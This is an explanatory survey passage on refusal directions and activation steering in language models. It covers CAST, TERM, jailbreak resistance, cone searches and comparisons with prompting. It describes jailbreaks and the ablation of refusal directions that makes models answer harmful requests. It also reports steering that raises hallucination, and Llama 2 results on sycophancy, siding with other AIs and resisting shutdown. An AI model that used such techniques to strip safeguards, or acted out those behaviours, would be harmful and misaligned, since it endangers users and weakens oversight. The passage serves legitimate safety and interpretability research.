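Here α is the strength, and f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 otherwise. The condition depends on the similarity between x and its projection onto c. Apart from a small non-linear adjustment, this similarity is the absolute value of cos(x, c), so it measures how much the activation overlaps with c in either direction. CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets it, CAST adds v at every later step of the answer.

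Lee and colleagues built v by taking 100 ordinary instructions and attaching 100 refusing or complying openings to each, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". The refusing and complying sets use the same instructions, so their topics cancel. They built c by contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories with ordinary instructions. For both vectors, they used the first principal component instead of the mean difference. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the training prompts.

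The search gave very different rules for different models. The rule for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, classifies a prompt as harmful if the similarity at layer 2 is above 0.558. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the similarity at layer 7 has to be *below* 0.048. A developer therefore has to fit a new rule for each model.

All seven models tested refused far fewer harmless prompts when steering was conditional. They refused 46% to 98.6% of harmless prompts with unconditional steering and 1.8% to 6.8% with conditional steering. In Hermes 2 Pro, adding the refusal vector to every prompt raised refusals from 19.3% to 98.0% on harmful prompts, but also from 1.0% to 91.8% on harmless ones. With conditional steering, the model refused 83.3% of the harmful prompts and 2.4% of the harmless ones. Conditional steering increased refusals of harmful prompts least in Qwen 1.5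 32B, which already refused 80.7% of them without steering and refused 86.7% with it.

CAST can also combine conditions, for example to refuse legal questions as well as hate speech. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside one subject, which might suit a health assistant. This worked better for subjects far from the others in meaning. For example, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal questions.

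These over-refusal figures are easy to overrate, though, because the harmless test prompts were ordinary requests, such as naming two countries that use the euro. Almost any detector can tell these from a request for a misogynistic insult. CAST's own tests include few of the hard cases, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and harmful questions disguised as harmless ones.

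### A defence without a preset refusal direction

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, ran CAST on such cases while testing their own method. They used seven kinds of jailbreak, including role play, translation and requests written in cipher, as well as XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless prompts with alarming wording.

Their method, TERM, has no refusal vector. It watches how widely the model spreads its attention. If one part of a layer puts weights p₁ to p_K on K earlier tokens, its normalised entropy is

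H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

H is 0 when all the attention falls on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly across all tokens. With four tokens, H is 0.5 when two of them each get half the attention.

TERM averages H over the last part of the prompt to get a baseline. As the model writes, it computes the same average over the most recent tokens and subtracts the baseline and a small margin. It rescales the result and keeps a running average C, which lies between 0 and 1 and grows when attention stays unusually diffuse. C then controls how much of one layer's own update enters the residual stream:

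x_out = x_in + ω · update, where ω = 1 − βC, but never less than −1

When C is near 0, the layer works normally. As C grows, the update shrinks. If β is large enough, the update eventually changes sign, so the model subtracts what the layer would have added.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of jailbreaks the model resisted, and the second is its over-refusal rate, averaged over XSTest and OKTest. AdaSteer, an earlier method, steers along fixed directions with a strength set separately for each prompt.

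| Model | No defence | CAST | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 / 5.6 | 63.4 / 5.0 | 91.9 / 2.1 | 97.0 / 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4 / 5.0 | 42.0 / 4.4 | 91.7 / 8.9 | 98.4 / 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3 / 13.7 | 34.1 / 18.1 | 85.9 / 7.2 | 89.3 / 6.8 |

CAST helped in Llama but did almost nothing in Qwen, and it resisted none of the cipher attacks in any of the three models. This is what one would expect of a detector trained on plainly worded harmful prompts: if the disguise hides the harm from the switch, the refusal vector never goes in. (Dang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and they had more reason to tune TERM than CAST.)

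TERM did best on both measures in all three models. Its answers to ordinary instructions also stayed about as good as the undefended models' answers, winning about half of the comparisons with them. AdaSteer resisted 86% to 92% of the attacks even though it uses fixed directions, so the results don't show that fixed directions are the problem. This suggests that adapting the steering strength to the prompt matters more than doing without a target.

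Dang and colleagues also removed parts of TERM one at a time in Llama 3.1 8B. Without the prompt baseline, the model still resisted 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of harmless prompts. Without the running average, it resisted 94.0% and refused 83.4%. Removing either part therefore makes the intervention act like an unconditional refusal vector, causing the model to refuse most harmless prompts too. When they kept ω from going below zero, so that TERM could weaken a layer's update but not reverse it, resistance fell to 41.7%, close to the 38.1% of the undefended model. Nearly all of the protection therefore comes from reversing the update.

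It is unclear why reversing an update should make a model refuse. Dang and colleagues later measured a refusal direction in Llama and found that TERM moved activations for one type of jailbreak towards it and activations for harmless XSTest prompts away from it. TERM may therefore act on the refusal direction indirectly. However, this is a correlation in one model, and they did not test whether ablating the direction would disable the defence. They also left attacks designed to defeat TERM, and attacks spread over several turns, to future work. An attacker who knows about the entropy signal might look for prompts that keep it low.

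### Why one model is not enough

TERM's benefit varies widely even within a model family. It raised resistance from 44.6% to 87.0% in Qwen3 1.7B, but only from 66.7% to 68.4% in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 14B, resistance rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, while over-refusal more than doubled, from 2.9% to 7.4%. Size alone would not have predicted this pattern, since the 32B model gained more than the 8B model.

This matters most for Refusal Activation Steering, because Borah and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B. That model may be easy to steer towards refusal. Of the three models Dang and colleagues tested, it was the only one in which CAST gave a large benefit, and in Siu and colleagues' plain-addition test, adding a direction made it refuse every harmless request. A test on one model can show that a defence is possible, but not how often it would work on other models or how much of the result is due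 to the method rather than the model.

The effect of the same vector can reverse as its strength changes. Siu and colleagues steered five models that had lost most of their refusals, including two that hobbyists had fine-tuned to comply with everything. At strength 1, attack success fell by 10–20%, with few extra refusals of harmless prompts. At strengths 2 and 3, an ablated Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers more often than it had without steering. Refusal therefore does not simply increase along the direction, and developers would have to check each model at the exact strength they plan to use.

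## Intervention experiments: whether refusal is one direction or many

Arditi and colleagues' procedure returns one vector per model, so it could not show whether others exist. Later experiments found several refusal directions by searching for them directly, measuring activations at different tokens, and studying refusals that have little to do with safety. Yet most of these directions have much the same effect when researchers add them to a model's activations. The most likely explanation is that models represent refusal in several dimensions and that later layers respond to many of them similarly.

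### Searching for directions by gradient descent

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, learned refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They start with a random unit vector r, keep the model frozen, and adjust r step by step to lower a loss with three parts:

loss = L_ablate + 0.2 · L_add + L_retain

L_ablate is small if the model answers harmful prompts once r is ablated. L_add is small if adding r makes the model refuse harmless prompts. L_retain penalises any change that ablating r causes in the answers to harmless prompts.

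The experiments covered seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the learned vector produced harmful answers about as often as ablating the difference in means (80.3% against 79.7% in Llama 3 8B), but with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference in means reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA from 61.1% to 52.8%, while ablating the learned vector reduced it only to 56.7%. We would expect this if the difference in means contains features besides refusal.

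The same search can look for a whole region of directions. A cone, in this sense, is the set of vectors that can be made by adding non-negative multiples of a few basis vectors:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

The cone is a quarter of a plane when it has two basis vectors at right angles. To find a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues start with n random basis vectors. At each step they draw random directions from the cone, compute the loss for those directions and the basis vectors, adjust the basis, and restore the right angles. They include a separate loss term for the basis vectors because these are the edges of the cone, where performance tends to degrade first.

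They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, and tested each cone by sampling 256 random directions from it and ablating them one at a time. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. Results for Gemma 2 2B declined sharply beyond four dimensions, and results for small Qwen models declined faster than those for large ones.

A cone doesn't necessarily mean that there are several mechanisms. Suppose that only d = (1, 0) causes refusal. The vectors b₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and b₂ = (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles, but both have a positive component along d, and so does every non-negative combination of them. (Negative multiples are excluded because b₁ − b₂ = (0, 1.41) has no component along d.) Adding any vector in this cone would therefore produce refusal, even though only d causes it.

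Ablation is a harder test for the single-direction explanation. Ablating b₁ from an activation at (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), so half the refusal component remains. In a five-dimensional cone around a single direction, there would be at least one edge whose ablation leaves 80% or more of that component. Wollschläger and colleagues tested their cones by ablation, so a single direction probably can't explain all of their results, unless a small reduction in the refusal component is enough to make a model answer. A single direction would explain why the larger cones work less well.

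Their stronger evidence comes from directions that don't interfere with each other. Orthogonal directions can still interfere. Ablating a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means also reduced the difference-in-means component of activations in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which holds when ablating either direction leaves the cosine between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer considered. They added a penalty for violations to the loss and still found several directions per model.

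These directions are weaker than the difference in means, which jailbroke models 53% to 80% of the time when ablated, depending on the model. An attack that searched for extra tokens to suppress the first of these directions succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction. The attack shows that input tokens alone can suppress the direction, so it isn't just an artifact of the search that found it. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of the independent directions also added up, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain.

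Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated by adding or ablating the difference-in-means direction. The search could therefore find new directions that reproduce its effects, but was poorly suited to finding a kind of refusal that the difference-in-means direction doesn't control.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a contrast between the two kinds of prompt mixes the harmfulness of a request with the decision to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow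 it, because models refused far less when the formatting tokens were missing.

The activations group by harmfulness at the last token of the request, and by whether the model will refuse at the last formatting token. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful requests at the first position and to other accepted requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1.

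Adding either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so their effects look the same under ordinary steering. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" test, in which refusing and recognising harm require different answers. They follow each request with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

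For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". The unchanged answer is weak evidence by itself, since a vector with no effect would give the same result. Zhao and colleagues' conference slides give stronger evidence with a request to make a bomb. The unsteered model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". A vector that made the request seem more harmful would have kept the answer at "Certainly".

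A reader of the forum post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that it may only promote words that express refusal in the context. They expected that, without the two fixed options, a steered model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". So the test gives good evidence that the two directions differ, but the refusal direction may represent something shallower than a decision to decline.

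Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in the activations, where a detector can still find it. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector from the harmfulness clusters. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

Two later papers also link the refusal direction more closely to the response than to the judgment of harm. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) studied models that accept speech and concluded that the direction is linked to refusal rather than specific to harmfulness. Ablating it turned between none and 75% of refusals into harmful answers, depending on the model. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and a co-author (2026) locate the final control of refusal in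 late layers, after the model has computed the refusal, and find that this control depends on the persona the model has adopted.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline safe requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Besides hate speech and help with crimes, the categories include incomplete requests, requests for something the model can't do, and questions that treat the model as human. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that don't.

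The directions differed considerably. In Gemma, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals caused by missing information or limited abilities.

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction on 100 prompts that should be refused and 100 that should not. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model got exactly half of each group right. If one direction captured justified refusals better than another, adding it should have raised refusals more on the prompts that should be refused than on the others. No direction did this to any useful extent. Overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% for all 11 directions in all three models.

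This result is less striking than it looks, because most of the models refuse almost everything at the reported steering strengths and so would look alike whichever vector was used. With Gemma, for example, every direction produced refusal rates of at least 92% in both groups. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found that the two refusal rates still rose together, although the directions for incomplete, unsupported and similar requests took effect a little more gradually.

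The directions did change how the models refused. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as human led to reminders that it is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

Ablation gave a very different result from addition. Ablating a single category's direction removed 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama and 1% to 74% in Qwen. Ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

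To see what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation down into a few active features. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small core of features ranked highly in all 11 categories. A larger group ranked highly in only one or a few categories, including features for terse "I don't understand" replies and for legal disclaimers.

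A simple calculation shows how a shared core could produce these results. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of the core and a part of its own, and that the core and all these parts are equally long and at right angles to each other. Any two categories then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the usual range. Adding any of the directions adds the core, so they all produce refusal, each with its own style. Ablating one of them removes only half of the core from an activation. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the core at full length but shrinks each separate part to an eleventh, so ablating the average removes 92% of the core.

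Arditi and colleagues' single direction may work partly because of the same averaging, since they drew their harmful prompts from several datasets. Of the 11 directions, the one computed from general safety prompts was closest to Arditi and colleagues', but ablating it ended only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, which fits this explanation badly. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating this direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% figure. Estimating a direction from only 32 prompts on each side adds noise, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

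### The machinery that different vectors share

If later layers treat different refusal vectors alike, the vectors should act through the same parts of the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, looked for those parts in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connected components and estimated how much each connection contributes to the effect of steering. They then steered the model while holding all but the most important connections at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect on the model's output scores.

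Two vectors were learned in Gemma and Llama, one by training on examples of the desired answers and the other on pairs of contrasting answers. These and the difference-in-means vector had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but their sets of important connections overlapped by about 90%. This measure of overlap is lenient, because it counts a small set entirely inside a larger one as a complete overlap. A second test is more convincing. The connections found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random sets twice as large carried less than 10%.

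Cheng and colleagues also studied how the vectors act on attention. An attention head scores the earlier tokens, which determines how much it reads from each, and computes values, which determine what it copies from them. Freezing all the scores at their unsteered levels weakened steering by only 8.83% on average, whereas freezing the values weakened it by 64%. The refusal vectors therefore work mainly by changing what the heads copy, rather than which tokens they read from. When Cheng and colleagues translated one Gemma head's contribution into words, they got terms close to "forbidden" for all three vectors.

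Much of a steering vector seems to be unnecessary. In Llama, keeping just 9 of the 3,072 numbers in the difference-in-means vector lowered its attack success rate by only about 5% on harmful prompts that weren't used to choose those numbers. The numbers that mattered also overlapped across the three vectors more than chance would predict. This helps explain how vectors with low cosine similarity can work in the same way, because cosine similarity depends on every number, including the many that have little effect on refusal.

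These results show that the vectors converge, but some convergence was to be expected because all three were applied at the same layer and targeted the same behaviour. Cheng and colleagues did not try other layers. Different reasons for refusing could also differ in earlier layers even if they share a route through the later ones.

### How training shapes the direction

All of these experiments start from finished chat models, so they can't show why refusal has the geometry it does. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. In the second, the model imitates answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third was preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one.

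Each cell below gives the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, followed by the over-refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model | Base model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

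Preference optimisation resisted attacks best in all three models. However, it needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, compared with 20,000 for the other two methods. This difference in data may explain some of its advantage and some of the differences in geometry. The comparison between the two kinds of imitation is more reliable.

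Each training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's to a different place. The directions from plain imitation and preference optimisation were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma, their cosine similarity was still between 0.72 and 0.8 in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations peaked in the middle-to-late layers under those two methods, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

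The training method also changed which components carry refusal. Nguyen and colleagues measured each component's effect by swapping its activations between harmful and harmless prompts. A positive score means the component promotes refusal. In Llama, the most important component after plain imitation was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal (−0.33). After training with reasoning, it was the feedforward network in layer 31, which promoted refusal (+0.90). In Gemma, all the components tested had similar positive effects (+0.24 to +0.47) after plain imitation and preference optimisation, but the effects were more uneven after training with reasoning. Qwen relied mainly on feedforward networks under all three methods.

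How well steering worked depended on both the training and the model. In Gemma, steering at the layers where the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations reduced the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points after training with reasoning, but by only 8 after plain imitation. Steering worked less well at the layers where swapping activations had the largest measured effect on refusal, with reductions of 5.8 and 4.6 points.

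Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed stable under steering. Llama's fell from 35.5% to zero after plain imitation, from 31.5% to 4% after training with reasoning, and from 28.5% to zero after preference optimisation. Random guessing would score 25%, so these versions of Llama were weak on the test even before steering. Scores near zero suggest that the steered Llama models had stopped giving usable answers.

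From results on nine trained models, Nguyen and colleagues propose a "trilemma" among three goals: refusal should not depend on a few fragile components, steering towards safety should not harm the model's other abilities, and developers should be able to correct refusal by editing a single component. No method achieved all three. The first and third goals conflict almost by definition, which explains much of the trilemma. If refusal is spread evenly across many components, editing one of them can't change it much. The second goal need not conflict with either. Plain imitation in Gemma seems to meet the first two goals, with refusal spread widely and accuracy steady at 53–55%. It seems to fail only the third, since steering a single attention head barely reduced successful attacks.

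*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that training on refusals with more varied opening phrases can spread refusal over more dimensions and make ablating a single vector less effective. Refusal may therefore look one-dimensional in many chat models partly because they were trained to refuse in the same few phrases.

### What "one direction" can still mean

Models represent refusal with more than one direction, but removing a single direction may still have most of the effect, so that removing more adds little. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this by comparing the difference in means with a larger set of directions in five chat models. Their method trains a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, removes the direction the classifier used, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. These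 directions span a subspace, which researchers can remove as a whole.

Removing the subspace suppressed refusal less effectively than ablating the single difference-in-means direction, and it left the activations of harmful prompts between the harmful and harmless groups. A second intervention flipped the activations to the opposite side, placing them in the harmless group, and worked about as well as ordinary ablation. Using only the leading directions kept most of the effect, and the text was nearly as fluent as the original model's. Removing the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts is evidently different from making a harmful prompt look harmless, and where the activations end up matters more than the number of directions.

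Other methods do gain from extra directions. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), ablating the difference in means from Qwen2.5 7B gave an attack success rate of 65%. Ablating directions found by a new method gave 77% with one direction, 75% with three and 96% with five. Five directions from the cone search gave 72%. In Qwen3 1.7B, the new method reached 94%, compared with 80% for the difference in means. Part of that gain may come from general damage to the model, because ablating random directions also raised its attack success rate, from 22% to 45%. This did not happen in the larger models.

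The main change that safety training makes to activations is closer to a single refusal direction in some model families than in others. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compared chat models with their base versions and subtracted the changes that harmful and harmless prompts had in common. The largest remaining change had an average cosine similarity with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction of 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50 in Qwen2.5 7B.

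The claim that refusal is one direction holds up best as a claim about control. For many chat models, a single vector, computed from the right layer and mixture of prompts, has a large influence on whether the model refuses. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes a study of Llama 3 8B in which a dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller ones at right angles to it, such as one for role play, adjusted the result. A developer may need only the dominant direction to make a model refuse more, but would have to protect the smaller ones as well to be sure that nobody can switch refusal off.

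## Comparative trials: steering other behaviours, against prompting and fine-tuning

Refusal is an unusually easy target for steering, since a single vector often controls it. Developers would like the same control over other behaviours, such as flattery or making things up, but for these they have a simple alternative in prompting. In direct comparisons, a good prompt usually beats a vector made by averaging activations. Vectors learned by gradient descent come much closer to matching prompts, and they hold up better when users try to persuade the model to ignore its instructions. However, steering can weaken refusal, even when its purpose is unrelated to safety.

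### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. They computed each vector using 290 to 1,000 pairs of multiple-choice answers, rescaled the vectors to a common length, and tested them on 50 new questions per behaviour. The score was the average probability the model gave to the answer that showed the behaviour.

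They also wrote a short system prompt for each behaviour, such as "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good" for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The table shows results for the 13B model, with the vectors added at strength 1.

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector only | System prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
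| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The paper calls accepting shutdown "survival instinct", although a high score means the model is willing to be switched off. The vector alone scored higher than the prompt alone on four behaviours, and combining the two scored highest on five. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have had a larger effect.

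Multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to what a steered model writes. In the 7B model, the refusing option had an average probability of 0.42 with the refusal vector subtracted and 0.89 with it added. But when the model wrote its own answers, GPT-4 rated them almost the same for refusal, at 4.60 out of 10 with the vector subtracted and 4.62 with it added. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised the rating of written answers from 0.58 to 1.26. Other vectors worked in both settings. For example, the vector for preferring immediate rewards raised the rating of written answers from 1.65 to 4.38.

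On five of the seven behaviours, fine-tuning the 7B model on the same questions changed its written answers more than adding the vector at strength 1 did. The rating for accepting correction rose from 2.82 to 6.49 with fine-tuning and to 4.70 with steering. Fine-tuning failed on sycophancy, where the rating fell to zero. Fine-tuning took ten minutes on two graphics processors, while computing a vector took less than five minutes on one.

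Panickssery and colleagues report no significant loss of general ability. On a two-option version of MMLU, a knowledge test, the unsteered 13B model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and steering moved this to between 0.57 and 0.65. The fall to 0.57 came from subtracting the hallucination vector, as a developer would to make a model more truthful. Since guessing gives 0.5, this fall removes nearly half of the model's lead over guessing, although part of it may be noise because the test had only 570 questions.

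### Fifty behaviours against a one-line prompt

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote five prompts to produce each behaviour and five to produce its opposite or a neutral behaviour. They paired every prompt with 20 questions and used the difference in mean activations at layer 15 as the steering vector. The prompt they compared with steering was only a description of the persona, beginning with "You are". GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

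| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth kind, writing style, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Tan, Chanin and colleagues found similar unevenness in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024).

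Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. For example, a Marie Curie vector might change the tone of an answer without leading the model to mention radium. The scores fit this explanation, but the prompt also had the simpler advantage of putting Curie's name in the text, where every layer could use it, while the vector was added only at layer 15. They tried no other layer, and a different one might have narrowed the gap with prompting.

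Steering's largest gains over prompting were on some of the misalignment behaviours. It raised hallucination scores more than 60 points higher than prompting did. Developers train chat models not to make things up, which probably makes the models resist a prompt that asks for it. A steering vector can get around that resistance. So steering may outperform prompting most clearly at producing the behaviours that developers least want.

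The steered answers were also much worse as answers. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, against about 80 for prompting, and their coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20. The trait became more pronounced at first and then faded as the strength increased, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. The averages cover all trials, so they may include strengths that no developer would choose. With more contrast examples, the vector for a vegan persona tolerated higher strengths before the text broke down. (Bas and Novak describe fine-tuning as a third method but give no scores for it.)

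### AxBench

A fairer comparison would tune the strength first. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark that does this for hundreds of concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees". The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another model then scores the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the final score is the harmonic mean:

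score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean penalises a method that does well on one measure by sacrificing another. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a fluent answer that is all about apple trees and ignores the instruction gets 0. For each concept, the benchmark selects the best steering strength on five instructions and tests it on five others.

Prompting averaged 0.894 across two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, while difference in means averaged 0.239. Two learned interventions scored in between. LoReFT, which learns an edit that depends on the activation it changes, scored 0.741, and the simpler ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction, scored 0.543.

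Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder scored lowest, at 0.165, even though the benchmark took its concepts from the labels of such features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this score understates how well the features can steer. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised method, steering with them worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices. The low score may therefore be partly due to the labels rather than the directions.

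AxBench is a hard test for an averaged vector, so a low score on it doesn't contradict the strong results on refusal. Chat models already refuse some requests, and a refusal vector only has to trigger that behaviour. They don't normally bring up apple trees while explaining a recipe, so a vector for that topic has to keep the model mentioning them while it still explains the recipe.

### Learning a vector from its effect on the output

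Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, attribute the weak results of averaging to where the activations are taken. Contrastive activation addition takes them at the answer letter, so it works only if the activation there represents the behaviour that the letter stands for. Cao and colleagues tested this with a question about whether to keep a find of buried gold secret. They appended the letter for keeping it, added the averaged wealth-seeking vector, and let Llama 2 7B continue. The model replied that it could not recommend keeping the gold. Panickssery and colleagues had found that the model usually justifies whatever letter it is given, but their example was a harmless question about religion. Cao and colleagues saw a mismatch between the letter and the continuation most often when the letter stood for something unethical.

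Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), starts from a vector of zeros and adjusts it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights frozen. Each training example has a question, a response T that shows the target behaviour and a response O that shows the opposite. Write p(T) for the probability of T in the unsteered model and p(T | v) for its probability when v is added. Then

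g = log( p(T | v) / p(T) ) − log( p(O | v) / p(O) )

loss = −log σ(βg)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant. At the start v has no effect, so g is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If v later doubles the probability of T and halves that of O, g rises to 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. In a random half of the training steps, the method subtracts v instead and swaps the two responses, so that training also makes −v produce the opposite behaviour.

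Averaging computes a vector from the model's activations as it processes text, without testing the resulting vector's effect. Training with the preference loss runs the later layers with the vector applied and updates the vector according to the result. A topic difference between the two sides always affects an average, but it affects the learned vector only if it helps make response T more likely than response O. The loss compares responses and doesn't require any two groups of activations to move apart, unlike the contrastive losses that train a model to separate harmful from benign text.

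Llama 2 7B answered 73% of harmful questions when steered with the learned vector, and none when unsteered or steered with either of two averaged vectors. Subtracting the learned vector reduced the success rate of one jailbreak, which appends a string of optimised characters to the question, from 16% to zero. But those characters were optimised against the unsteered model, so this result is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who knows about the vector.

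The averaged vectors failed in this test, but averaging can work on this model, since Arditi and colleagues jailbroke it by ablating a difference in means. They averaged activations over prompts, before the model had produced any answer, and they edited every layer instead of one. Either difference could explain their better result.

Adding the power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors together made the answers more power-seeking than the power-seeking vector alone did (2.67 against 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 4), and more wealth-seeking than the wealth-seeking vector alone did. Hewitt's counterexamples show that sums of learned vectors do not always behave this way. Steering with any of four persona vectors left MMLU accuracy within half a percentage point of its original 45.9%.

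### Why the choice of loss matters

BiPO did badly on AxBench when *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two other ways of learning a vector. One is plain imitation, which trains the vector to make the steered response likely. The other is the paper's own preference loss, RePS. In the table, the Gemma 2 column averages the same four model-and-layer combinations as before. The Gemma 3 models wrote longer answers on a smaller set of concepts, so scores are comparable only within a column.

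| Method | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Vector learned with RePS | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Vector learned by imitation | 0.65 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | – | – |
| Vector learned with BiPO | 0.19 | – | – |

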